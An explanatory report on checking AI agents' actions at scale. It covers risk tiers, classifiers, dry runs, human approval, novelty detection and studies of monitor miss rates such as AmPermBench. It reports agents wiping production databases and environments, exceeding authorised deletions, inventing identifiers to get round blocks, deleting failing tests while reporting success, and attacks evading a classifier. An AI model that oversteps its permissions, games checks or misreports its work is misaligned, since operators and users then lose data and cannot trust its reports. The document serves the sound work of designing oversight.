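# Speed and safety in checking AI agents' actions on unfamiliar inputs at high volume

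## What has to be decided for each action

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a working definition of an AI agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code, querying an outside service or sending a message. Most agents today run on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, and they act by producing text in a special format that other software carries out. An agent's mistake, such as refunding the wrong customer, can do damage before anyone reads about it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no damage until someone relies on it.

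An agent's operator has to decide how much to check each action the agent proposes, and when. A person could decide this case by case for an agent that acts twenty times a day, but a service that acts a million times a day needs a rule that also covers requests unlike any it has received before.

### From request to effect

A tool is a function that a program outside the model makes available to it. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting models to other systems. In *Tools* (2026), part of its specification, each tool has a unique name and a schema that formally defines the arguments it accepts. A tool call is a request to run one tool with particular arguments.

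A customer tells a shop's AI agent that one of two lamps arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order with one tool, then writes a call to a refund tool, giving the order number, amount and payment account as arguments. The call is a few lines of structured text, and no money has moved yet. The client, which is the program that runs around the model, sends the call to the server that hosts the tool. The server issues the refund and returns a result, which the client adds to the text the model reads before its next step. To stop the refund, a check has to run after the model writes the call and before the server executes it.

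The refund is a state-changing call because it changes a system outside the model. A state-changing call that takes effect in the real system is a live call. The lookup is read-only. An operator cannot always tell from a tool's label whether the tool is read-only. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) post, a tool's maker may mark it read-only, but the mark is only a hint, and nothing enforces it. Under the standard, an unmarked tool counts as state-changing and possibly destructive.

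Live calls can go wrong in two ways, which *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) calls clean and silent failure. If the refund tool rejects a malformed order number, the failure is clean, because the agent gets an error and can try again. If the agent supplies a valid number that belongs to another order, the failure is silent. The payment goes through and the tool reports success, so nothing prompts anyone to check. In Althoubi's example, an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 of a source file that has shifted by a line since the agent read it, and the edit overwrites the wrong code without an error. In Althoubi's tests, a one-line shift made edits of this type corrupt 99.1% of files. The shifts were artificial, so the figure shows how badly edits by line number fail when a file has shifted, but not how often agents run into the problem.

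Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar real cases from the company's internal log of incidents with its agents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. Another tried to run migrations against a production database. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent tried to delete the job with the closest name on a computing cluster, although it might have been someone else's. The agents were trying to help, and a check for malformed commands would not have flagged any of these actions.

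### Four things to do with a proposed call

The operator can let the call run live immediately. This adds no delay, and it makes sense when a mistake can do little harm or is easy to reverse. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files without asking. In its automatic mode it also edits files inside the user's project without a further check, because version control lets the user review those edits. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes a rule engine that gives each call a risk score between 0 and 1 and approves those that score below a lower threshold.

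The operator can run the call after an inline check, a judgement on the proposed call that does not rehearse it. The simplest kind is a fixed rule. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines its checks, which it calls gates, as functions

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}.

For the lamp, such a function could test whether the order exists, whether it belongs to this customer and whether the amount exceeds what the customer paid. If a gate rejects the call, the tool never runs, and the agent gets a reason and may plan again. Althoubi's checks, which are also deterministic, establish whether an action can run validly and unambiguously as written, but not whether it is the right action. A refund for the unbroken lamp would pass all the tests above if both lamps cost the same. Other inline checks ask a second language model whether the action is right. That model can compare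 the call with what the customer wrote, but it can get the comparison wrong.

A dry run simulates the call and predicts its effect without changing the real system, whereas an inline check has to infer the effect from the call's arguments. For the refund, the payment software might return the entries it would write, including the account, the amount and the resulting balance. A dry run offers no protection unless a rule, model or person compares the prediction with the request and decides whether to allow the call.

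The operator can also hold the call for a person, who approves, corrects or refuses it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes doing this by default for every irreversible call, and an exception is possible only if the instructions the agent is following have already been verified. Reversible calls run without a prompt, through a transaction buffer (in databases, a transaction is a group of changes that the system can commit or undo together). *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, one of three common patterns, in which the agent runs alone until a risk signal, such as sensitive data or low confidence, halts it for human input.

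On May 1, 2026, cybersecurity agencies of the United States and allied countries, including Australia and the United Kingdom, issued guidance on AI agents. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI* (2026) lists mandatory human approval for high-risk actions among its recommendations. The trade publication CyberScoop reports that the guidance leaves it to the people who build the system, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. This detail matters more for the design, because an agent that could classify a refund it was about to issue as routine would be setting its own level of supervision.

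Any of these checks can end in refusal, so refusal is not a fifth treatment. The treatments can also be used in sequence. For example, an inline check may flag a call, a dry run may show an odd balance, and a person may then decide.

### What a check can prevent depends on when it comes

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and distinguished three points at which a system can verify an agent's actions. It can check the whole planned sequence of actions before any of it runs, check each action just before it runs, or analyse the record after the task ends.

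Checking the plan is the only one of these that can stop a bad sequence before its first step. Changing the email address on a shop account, resetting the password and sending a refund to a new card are each routine, but in that order within two minutes they look like theft. However, the check needs the complete plan, and many agents choose each step only after reading the result of the last. Of the 38 studies, 15 check at this stage, and most of those assume a finite workflow laid out in advance.

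Checking each action just before it runs works even when the agent develops its plan as it goes. The check can prevent harm from the current call, but it has no access to steps the agent has not yet generated. The agent also carries on after a call is blocked. A survey by Dantas and colleagues describes an experiment on τ-Bench, a test set of simulated customer-service tasks, in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents kept inventing customer identifiers to get around the block. The survey rates the certainty of this result as very low because it comes from one study with two models and nobody has replicated the figures. Even so, it is reason enough not to treat the number of blocked calls as a measure of safety.

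An after-the-fact check inspects a live call once it has run. It cannot prevent that call's harm, but it may catch a reversible mistake early enough for someone to undo it, and it can stop the next call of the same kind. Unlike earlier checks, it can examine the call's real effect instead of predicting it. Silent failures weaken this advantage. Althoubi points out that a test still passes if an edit corrupts a part of the file that the test does not cover. An inspector who reads only the tool's own report of success will also miss the failure.

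Inline checks, dry runs and human holds usually act on a single call before it executes. A call that runs live immediately can only be inspected afterwards, unless someone has already vetted the plan it belongs to.

### Two errors and three costs

A check's miss rate is the share of harmful calls it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless calls it blocks. Because harmless calls vastly outnumber harmful ones, even a very low false-alarm rate can mean that most blocked calls are harmless. A stricter threshold usually lowers the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate. A miss lets the harmful call do its damage, while a false alarm often leads only to a retry, because the agent finds another route.

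Checks add delay and use computing and human attention. The delay accumulates because an agent generally waits for one call to finish before making the next. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how the coding tool Cursor checks calls with a small model. They rejected running the check as a separate service because that would have added a network trip before every reviewed call.

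The amount of computation varies enormously with the type of check. *NOMOS* (2026) compares a rule-based gate with a verifier that consults a language model. The gate took 3 microseconds per decision on average. The verifier needed 347 model calls over 250 simulated conversations, one for each state-changing decision. The number of tasks the agent completed did not differ significantly between the two on this benchmark. Few studies make such comparisons. Dantas and colleagues tabulate the overhead of six enforcement systems, but only one has a figure in milliseconds, and no study in their review reports how checking affects the time a whole task takes.

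The attention that checks require is harder to measure. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code accept 93% of the permission prompts they see, and that repeated prompting leads people to stop reading closely. Gomes and McPeak say the same of their users. Both are developers explaining why they moved from human prompts to automatic checks. The 93% figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, since careful reviewers would also accept most prompts if most calls were harmless. But it does mean that reviewers spend nearly all their effort on calls they end up approving. The verification budget is the total computing time, money, delay and attention available for checks in a given period.

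### A service with a million calls a day

An invented service makes these quantities concrete. All its figures are made up for easy arithmetic.

The service handles 1,000,000 state-changing calls a day. Of these 50,000 are novel, meaning that the request, or the combination of tool, arguments and context, is unlike those on which the service has a track record. One novel call in 500 is harmful, against one familiar call in 10,000. In each group 10% of calls are irreversible, and harm is equally common among reversible and irreversible calls. A harmful irreversible call costs 100 units and a harmful reversible one costs 1. With no checks at all, the day looks like this:

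| Type of call | Calls a day | Harmful calls | Cost of each | Expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novel, irreversible | 5,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Novel, reversible | 45,000 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Familiar, irreversible | 95,000 | 9.5 | 100 | 950 |
| Familiar, reversible | 855,000 | 85.5 | 1 | 85.5 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 195 | | 2,125.5 |

The expected loss is about 2,126 units a day. Irreversible calls are a tenth of the harmful calls but account for 92% of the loss. Novel calls are 5% of the traffic but account for about half the loss, so the expected loss from an average novel call is about twenty times that from a familiar one.

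Irreversible actions may be rarer in real traffic. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers of its models, Anthropic found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. Its model Claude classified the calls, judging each from its own context. The sample covers all kinds of tool calls, whereas the invented 10% applies only to state-changing calls.

A dry run in the example takes 3 seconds and catches 80% of harmful calls. The limit is 100,000 dry runs a day, enough for one call in ten. These take 300,000 seconds of computing, or three and a half machines running around the clock. A dry run of every call would take about 35 machines and delay each call by 3 seconds. Deciding which calls should get the 100,000 dry runs is a separate problem.

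If a check caught all 195 harmful calls in a day's million but wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless ones, it would block about 10,000 harmless calls a day, and fewer than 2 in every 100 blocked calls would be harmful. People who had to review those blocks would soon learn to allow the calls without checking them. People couldn't review every call either, because at half a minute each, a million calls would fill more than a thousand eight-hour shifts a day. Anthropic sees a milder form of this in its own data, where people have some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The company suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

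Operators can't rely on experience, the usual remedy, when an input is novel. To be 95% confident that a kind of call does harm less than once in 500, an operator needs to see about 1,500 independent calls of that kind pass without harm, because (1 − 1/500)^1,500 is roughly 0.05. For a limit of one in 10,000, the number is about 30,000. A common type of refund reaches these numbers quickly, but a novel input has few predecessors or none, and any silent failures among them will have been recorded as successes. The invented service has a known harm rate for novel calls, whereas a real operator has at best an average over earlier novel calls, and the next one may be worse.

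At low volume this would be tolerable, because someone could spend an afternoon on a strange request. In the example, a novel call arrives every 1.7 seconds, mixed in with the routine ones, and a dry run takes 3 seconds, so there is little time to make up for the thin track record on novel calls. High volume also multiplies the effect of a single misjudgement. If a product recall sends 2,000 customers to the shop within an hour with the same unfamiliar request, and the agent misreads it the same way each time, the shop may have issued 2,000 wrong refunds before anyone inspects the first.

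## Sorting actions by the harm a mistake would do

Operators can decide how to check a million agent actions a day by sorting them into risk tiers, with every action in a tier getting the same amount of checking. For example, someone decides once how to check refunds to the original payment card, and software applies that decision to every such refund. The drawback is that if a type of action is put in the wrong tier, every action of that type gets the wrong amount of checking.

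In the invented service, 900,000 of the daily calls are reversible, with a total expected loss of 175.5 units. Suppose the operator lets this tier run unchecked but misclassifies one in twenty irreversible calls as reversible. The error adds 5,000 calls to the tier, an increase of about half a percent, and roughly one harmful call a day. But it adds 97.5 units of expected loss, raising the tier's total by more than half.

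### Rating a call

The operator first lists the agent's tools and what each can change. The operator then rates every kind of state-changing call on four criteria: whether the operator can undo it, how much damage it can do if it is wrong (its blast radius), whether its effect reaches outside the operator's systems, and how clearly someone authorised it.

An action is reversible in practice only if somebody notices the mistake in time. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) rates the actions of a coding agent in an example session. The agent's task was to fix a bug in how a program reads dates, without touching anything outside one file. It fixed the bug and tidied the file, but also deleted two failing tests elsewhere and changed a setting in the team's automated build. Version control could restore the tests, but the agent reported at the end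 that all tests now passed and didn't mention the deletions, so the user had no reason to look for them. The agent did disclose the changed setting, which affected the whole team.

A scale with fixed examples helps different people rate blast radius similarly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 10 that the company used to grade sessions its safety systems had flagged. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A separate scale measures how explicitly the user asked for the action.

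Anthropic's harm scale combines reversibility and blast radius in one number. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026), a proposed design for organisations staffed by AI agents, treats them as separate axes that together determine who may approve a change. Separating them is useful because each calls for different protection. A wrong price in a shop's catalogue is easy to correct but affects every buyer until then, so limiting how many products one call can change would help. That limit wouldn't help with a refund to the wrong card, which affects one customer but may be impossible to recover.

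An action's reach outside the operator's systems should have its own rating because the operator can't undo outside effects alone. A shop can correct its own ledger, but it needs a bank's help to recover a payment, and it can't take back an email that a customer has read.

Authorisation is the hardest of the four to rate, because people give it in ordinary language and agents apply it more broadly than people intended. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), an audit of coding agents at work, describes a case in which the people in charge approved the deletion of one batch of files. The coordinating agent later deleted more files of the same kind in two further rounds without asking, although a rule forbade it to undo changes on its own. Its log recorded one of those rounds as having passed the scope check. An operator who relies on the agent's own records to establish what was authorised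 will repeat errors like this one.

Applied to some of the shop's calls, the ratings might look like this:

| Call | Can the shop undo it? | Who is affected by a mistake? | Leaves the shop's systems? | Clear authorisation? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a note to an order | Yes | One customer | No | Yes | Low |
| Give store credit for a broken lamp | Until the customer spends it | One customer | No | Yes | Low |
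| Refund the card that paid | Rarely | One customer | Yes | Yes | Middle |
| Refund a card added today | Rarely | One customer | Yes | Doubtful | High |
| Change the lamp's listed price | Yes, except for orders already placed | Every buyer | No | No | High |

The worst of the first three ratings sets the tier, because an average would let a small blast radius offset the fact that a payment can't be reversed. Clear authorisation can then lower the tier by one step, which is why a refund to the original card is in the middle tier.

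A user's authorisation should not be enough to permit every action, because a thief who has taken over an account will ask for a refund to a new card as clearly as its owner would. Claude Code has a similar limit. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes soft denials, which a direct and specific request from the user can override, from hard denials, which no request can override. Force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a code branch, falls under a soft denial, so "Force-push this branch" permits it but "clean up the repo" does not. The built-in hard denial covers sending code or secrets to outsiders.

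### The same command in different places

The table has two rows for refunds because the tool's name doesn't settle the tier. A rule that assigns tiers therefore needs at least the inputs of the gates described earlier:

tier(tool name, arguments, context) → {low, middle, high}.

A push, which copies code from a developer's machine to a shared repository, is routine if the repository is the team's private one but may leak the code if the repository is public. A hard reset, which returns a project's files to their last saved version, is harmless if everything has been saved but can otherwise destroy a day's work. In 2026, Anthropic updated Claude Code's checks so that its classifier, the model that judges proposed calls, considers where a push is going and whether a reset would discard unsaved changes. The update followed an exercise in which the safety company Apollo Research constructed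 attacks that got past the classifier. After the changes, the share of these attacks that succeeded fell from 12% to 7%.

Sometimes the relevant context is in a file that the command only refers to. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a standard command for deleting a program's build products and building it again. What it deletes depends on the project's Makefile, a file of build instructions. In one of the paper's two workspaces, the command removes a folder that the next build recreates, and in the other it removes the source code and the project's entire history. Since the command is identical in both, the operator has to inspect the Makefile or rehearse the command to know what it will delete.

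Looking up context takes time, so systems use names instead. Anthropic's documentation describes several such shortcuts in Claude Code. Auto mode normally allows pushes to the repository the agent is working in, but the classifier separately scrutinizes a push to a secondary branch called "production" or "release". By default, the classifier also treats any server with "prod" in its name as sensitive. Checking names takes almost no time and works in a company that names things consistently, but it would miss a live customer database called "main2" unless the operator listed it explicitly.

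The operator also has to decide what to assume when a fact is missing. The Model Context Protocol's defaults treat an unmarked tool as if it could do the most harm. Claude Code's classifier is more permissive and treats a repository as private unless its address or something in the conversation suggests otherwise. Treating every repository as public would block much ordinary work, but the permissive default is wrong when the repository is public, which is when a push does the most harm. Anthropic limits the damage with a rule that a private destination never makes it acceptable to send secrets or personal data there.

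The agent itself can also change the context. In Claude Code, each shared repository's address has a short name, and the agent can point that name at a different server. Auto mode therefore trusts only the addresses in place when the session began, according to Anthropic's description of its permission modes.

### Claude Code's three tiers

Auto mode is the most thoroughly documented tier system in wide use, although most of the documentation comes from Anthropic, which sells it. The company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for people who wanted to start a long task and leave it running unattended. It is now the default for new interactive sessions in the terminal.

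Read-only tools, such as those for opening files and searching text, run without a classifier check. Agents use them constantly, so this saves many classifier calls. These tools are exempt because reading a file does not damage it, but what an agent reads can make later harm possible. An agent that reads a password can send it somewhere in a later call, so protection depends on checking that call.

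Users can write rules that let more commands pass. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would allow any code to run, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still allow a destructive argument that the rule's author didn't foresee. A setting addresses this by sending every shell command to the classifier, but each command then has to wait for a decision.

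File edits inside the project also pass without a classifier call, so ordinary coding avoids the delay. Auto mode relies on version control to catch bad edits here, but version control can restore only what somebody has saved to it, and a review helps only if it happens before another program acts on the edited file. The exception is a list of protected paths, and Anthropic explains that Claude Code never automatically approves writes to them except in modes that bypass permission checks.

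Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and edits outside the project. Anthropic gives it more than twenty default rules in four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on untrusted things, and bypassing review or affecting other people. These groups largely overlap with the four ratings. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or, in the original design, its tool results. This keeps persuasive or hostile text away from the classifier. But it also means that if a user never named job "abc123", the classifier can't distinguish between the agent looking that name up and making it up.

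A few commands are so destructive that Claude Code handles them separately. By default, recognised attempts to delete the whole disk or the user's home directory don't go to the classifier, and Anthropic notes that a user's allow rule can't approve them either. The Japanese trade publication @IT describes a case from December 2025 that shows why these commands need separate handling. A user asked Claude Code to tidy up the packages in an old repository, and it ran a recursive delete on the entire home directory, including the store of saved passwords.

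### What a stress test found

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested these tiers in April 2026 with deliberately ambiguous requests. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts for routine tasks in running software: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The prompts vary in how specific the instruction is, how many targets it could match and how sensitive the environment is. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" leaves the agent to find the right job among others with similar names, some of which belong to other people.

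For each prompt, a fixed policy set which targets the agent was allowed to touch. The agent ran in an isolated environment with imitation command-line tools, and a second model compared each of its actions with the policy. A human annotator checked 50 actions and agreed with the second model on 44.

The agent attempted 253 state-changing actions, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81.0%. The two routes contributed differently:

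| Route | Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| File edits, never classified | 93 | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |
| Sent to the classifier | 160 | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| All | 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

So 36.8% of the actions never reached the classifier. The worst results came from clearing out stored files, where auto mode allowed 78 of 84 unsafe actions (92.9%). In 49 of those, the agent had used the file-editing tool to change the record of stored files. Agents tended to do this when they couldn't find the command they expected, and they weren't trying to evade the check. The edit had the same effect as a deletion command, but it belonged to a tier of actions that run unchecked.

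Most of the misses would have remained even if the classifier had also judged the 93 edits in the file-edit tier, because it often couldn't tell whose job or branch the agent was about to touch. With the same error rates as for the other actions, it would have caught about 15 of the 51 unsafe edits. The overall miss rate would have fallen from 81% to about 70%, and roughly 13 more safe actions would have been blocked.

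Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier was reacting to the apparent size of an action. It missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the prompt named a single target and 77.6% when the prompt used the widest selection. They acknowledge that part of this difference comes from the mix of tasks, and the pattern is weaker within individual tasks. Still, a command that deletes a colleague's single branch looks ordinary unless the check has access to the list of owners.

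These results are consistent with Anthropic's own miss rate of 17%. That figure comes from 52 dangerous actions in real sessions of Anthropic employees, which the employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. It describes the classifier alone, so the closer comparison is 70.3%. Anthropic's review of its own misses offers a plausible explanation for the large difference that remains. In most of them, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as consent. Ji and colleagues built their whole benchmark around the difficulty of judging what the user has allowed, by placing permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

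Neither percentage is likely to be right for another operator. Anthropic's set is small and leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. AmPermBench covers one agent model and four artificial kinds of task, with one run per prompt. Its designers also put the operational records inside the project folder, where edits go unchecked. How often such records are kept there depends on the project. Ji and colleagues suggest that unchecked edits could affect configuration management and data pipelines, where editing a file can change a running system.

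Since April, besides the checks on pushes and resets, Anthropic has added hard denials and moved the classifier to a newer model by default, so the 81% describes an earlier version of the product. The rule about file edits seems to still apply, since Wu and colleagues' October 2026 paper describes edits inside the project as exempt. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems rather than leave them to auto mode.

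### A deletion with no tier of its own

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with the AI agent from Replit, an online programming platform. He had declared a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed. According to a second-hand account in @IT, he told the agent eleven times in plain language to leave things alone. The agent still concluded that recreating the database tables was the cleanest way to fix a problem. It wiped the production database, destroying more than 1,200 records.

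On this account, the freeze existed only as text in a conversation. That is weak protection because, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, instructions influence what the model tries to do, while the program around the model enforces the permission rules. A twelfth instruction would have had the same weakness as the other eleven. If deleting production data had been in its own tier, with a rule that held such calls for a person to review, the deletion would have been held even if the agent thought it was the cleanest fix.

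The tier would have had to cover every way of reaching the database. AmPermBench shows that an agent readily takes another route when the usual one is missing, and a script can delete a table as effectively as a database tool. The most reliable way to enforce the tier is therefore to give the agent a database account without permission to delete production tables.

An agent given a minor task can still take a harmful action. @IT also describes an engineer at Amazon Web Services who used Kiro, the company's coding agent, to fix a minor bug in a tool for analysing cloud costs. Kiro had the permissions of a human operator, and it chose to delete the production environment and rebuild it. The tool was unavailable for 13 hours in one of the company's Chinese regions. If the operator had assigned tiers by task, this bug fix would probably have been in the lowest tier.

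### Signs that a tier needs redrawing

A single large loss in the low tier is strong evidence of a sorting mistake. In the invented service, no reversible call can cause a loss of more than 1 unit, so a loss of 100 units in that tier means that an irreversible call is in the wrong tier. A rise from 175 harmful calls a day to 190 would be much weaker evidence, because chance alone produces swings of that size. If the low tier runs unchecked, the operator will find large losses there only through complaints or by inspecting a sample of its calls.

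Operators should also check whether an agent can produce the same effect with tools in different tiers. The list of tools doesn't show this, so it helps to make a second list of effects to avoid, such as a deleted customer record, with every tool that could cause each one. If a file edit and a database command can both delete the record, they need the same tier when used that way.

When a tier is too strict, people find ways around it. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules to let shell commands through. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. These rules removed most of the strict tier's protection for the users who found its prompts most annoying.

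Repeated blocks are harder to interpret. At Gusto, a payroll company, the classifier refuses at least one call in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the check is useful. But that figure doesn't show how many of the refused calls were harmful. If the same destination is blocked repeatedly, Anthropic's documentation suggests that the classifier probably lacks a fact about it, and the remedy is to add it to the trusted list. Loosening the whole tier would also let through calls to destinations that nobody has vetted.

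Another warning sign is a tier that blocks many more safe actions as the stakes rise without catching many more unsafe ones. When Ji and colleagues moved their tasks from a low-impact to a high-impact environment, the false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. Among requests to restart services, auto mode blocked 13 of 40 safe actions. Such a check is probably responding more to the word "production" than to whether the user is allowed to make the change. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation in these cases instead of refusing.

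Being able to undo an action justifies a low tier only if someone catches mistakes in time to undo them. The shop can withdraw store credit only until the customer spends it. If customers usually spend it within two days and the shop reviews these credits once a week, most wrong credits will be spent before anyone sees them, so issuing store credit belongs with the irreversible actions.

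## Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A call's risk tier reflects how much harm a mistake would do, but not how likely a mistake is. In the hypothetical service, a novel call is twenty times as likely to be harmful as a familiar one. To act on that difference, the operator has to identify the 50,000 novel calls among each day's million before they run.

### New in appearance or new in what it requires

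Suppose the shop receives its first message in Swahili, from a customer asking for a refund on a broken lamp. The text is unlike anything in the shop's records, but the usual refund is still the right action. Another customer asks for the same refund in English and mentions that a replacement has already arrived. The usual refund would be wrong here, even though almost every word is familiar.

Image-classification researchers call a change in appearance a covariate shift and the arrival of an unknown class a semantic shift. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that common detectors measure either whether an input produces unusual features inside the classifier or whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, rather than whether the input is new. In one demonstration, they trained a classifier on airplanes,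 cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Training hadn't required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, so both produced similar features. A standard distance measure scored an AUROC of 0.537 at separating the dogs from the familiar classes. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random new case above a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. An agent that has never needed to ask about replacements could handle the second customer's request as an ordinary refund for much the same reason.

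### Counting what the agent has done before

The least compute-intensive way to recognise a new request is to count past requests of the same kind. Software assigns each call to a kind, such as "small refund to the card that paid, first refund on this order", and looks up how often that kind has occurred. This takes about as much computation as a rule-based gate. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a richer record, which includes the user's prompt, the sequence of calls and the source of each argument, and blocks calls that don't fit known legitimate executions. With such a record, software can distinguish a refund to a card number taken from the order from one to a card number taken from an email, even if the tool and amount are the same.

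The result depends on how the operator defines a kind. If the definition includes the exact amount and time, almost every refund is new, but if it includes only the tool's name, no refund is new. A count also misses any fact that the definition leaves out. For example, the refund for the replaced lamp belongs to a very common kind unless the software records whether the shop has sent a replacement.

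Counts reliably catch a tool that the agent has never used, which matters because new tools can disrupt other checks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that look for agents following instructions planted by an attacker. Their main dataset had 12,536 synthetic agent sessions and 103 tools. Detectors did about as well on tasks absent from their training data as on familiar ones. The researchers then hid the names of known tools to simulate new ones. As the share of recognisable tools fell from 100% to zero, the share of harmless sessions flagged rose from 19.2% to 65.7% for a detector based on tool counts and general behaviour, and from 4.5% to 73.7% for one that read the sequence of tools. Randomly hiding some tool names during training kept the sequence detector's rate between 5.3% and 7.0%.

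### Measuring the distance from past requests

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To judge whether a request is new, software can find the past request with the most similar embedding and measure the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. This takes one pass through a small model and a search. As a rough guide to the delay, *Trajectory Guard* (2026), a small model that looks for anomalies in agents' plans, takes 32 milliseconds, while judges built on large language models take 556 to 734.

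Distance groups paraphrases that a count might treat as separate kinds, but it misses small changes in wording that alter the right action. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains why a stricter threshold can't fix this. Let k be a past request, q⁺ a new request that needs the same response and q⁻ one that needs a different response. If

similarity(k, q⁻) ≥ similarity(k, q⁺),

every threshold that accepts q⁺ also accepts q⁻. This happens often in practice, because an added condition can change the answer while barely moving the embedding.

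Semantic caches provide some of the best data on how often systems mistake unfamiliar inputs for familiar ones. They store a language model's answers and reuse one when a new question is close enough to an old one, so a wrong reuse means the cache treated a new question as familiar. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, replayed five streams of requests with limits on wrong answers of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Fixed similarity thresholds of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 kept within the limit in only 9 or 10 of the 15 combinations of stream and limit. Even at 0.99, the rate of wrong answers reached 5.2 times the limit in the worst case. This is a good reason not to skip a check because a request closely resembles an old one, although a wrongly reused answer is not the same as a wrong refund.

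A threshold set for one embedding model is also of little use with another. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) found that nearest neighbours typically had a similarity of 0.55 under one model. Even two random requests scored higher than that on average under another model, so a threshold of 0.55 would have treated almost everything as familiar.

### Using disagreement and stated confidence

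Another approach is to give the request to several models and treat disagreement as a sign that it is unfamiliar. Each additional model requires another call, and the method misses inputs that mislead all the models in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading model families. Neither study tested tool calls, but both suggest that agreement between good models is weak evidence that a request is familiar.

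The operator can also ask a model how confident it is. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. Models reviewing finished work predicted average success rates of 61% to 77%, but the actual rates were 22% to 35%. An operator could correct for consistent overconfidence, but the estimates also barely separated successes from failures. Those made before the work began had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.64. On 87% of tasks, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether the agent would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

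These reviews cost $0.23 each, or $0.52 when the reviewer was told to hunt for bugs. They covered whole programming tasks, so a question about one refund would cost much less. A cheaper method is to read signs of error from the model's internal state. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) does this with data from the computation that produces the tool call, at negligible extra cost. This method needs a trained classifier, which may be unreliable on unfamiliar calls.

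| Signal | Extra cost per call | Novelty it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count of past calls of the same kind | A table lookup | Facts that the definition of a kind leaves out |
| Distance from past requests | A small model and a search | Small changes in wording that alter the right action |
| Disagreement between models | One call for each added model | Inputs that mislead every model in the same way |
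| Stated confidence | From a short extra answer to a full review | Inputs on which the model is confidently wrong |

### A test on unfamiliar failures

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these signals. It is hard to find inputs that are new to a commercial safety model, because its training data is vast and usually secret. The researchers therefore trained their own guard model, a classifier that judges whether a conversation is safe, on 85,164 conversations. They left seven types of failure out of the training data and used them for testing. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

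The guard model alone caught 38.8% of the unfamiliar failures on average. An ensemble of five guard models caught 37.1%, because their outputs were so correlated that they behaved much like one model. Adding a model's stated uncertainty to the single guard raised this to 41.2%. The best combination caught 45.7% and used two measures of novelty. The first, perplexity, measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. The second, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the guard's internal features are from those of past safe conversations, adjusted for how much those features normally vary.

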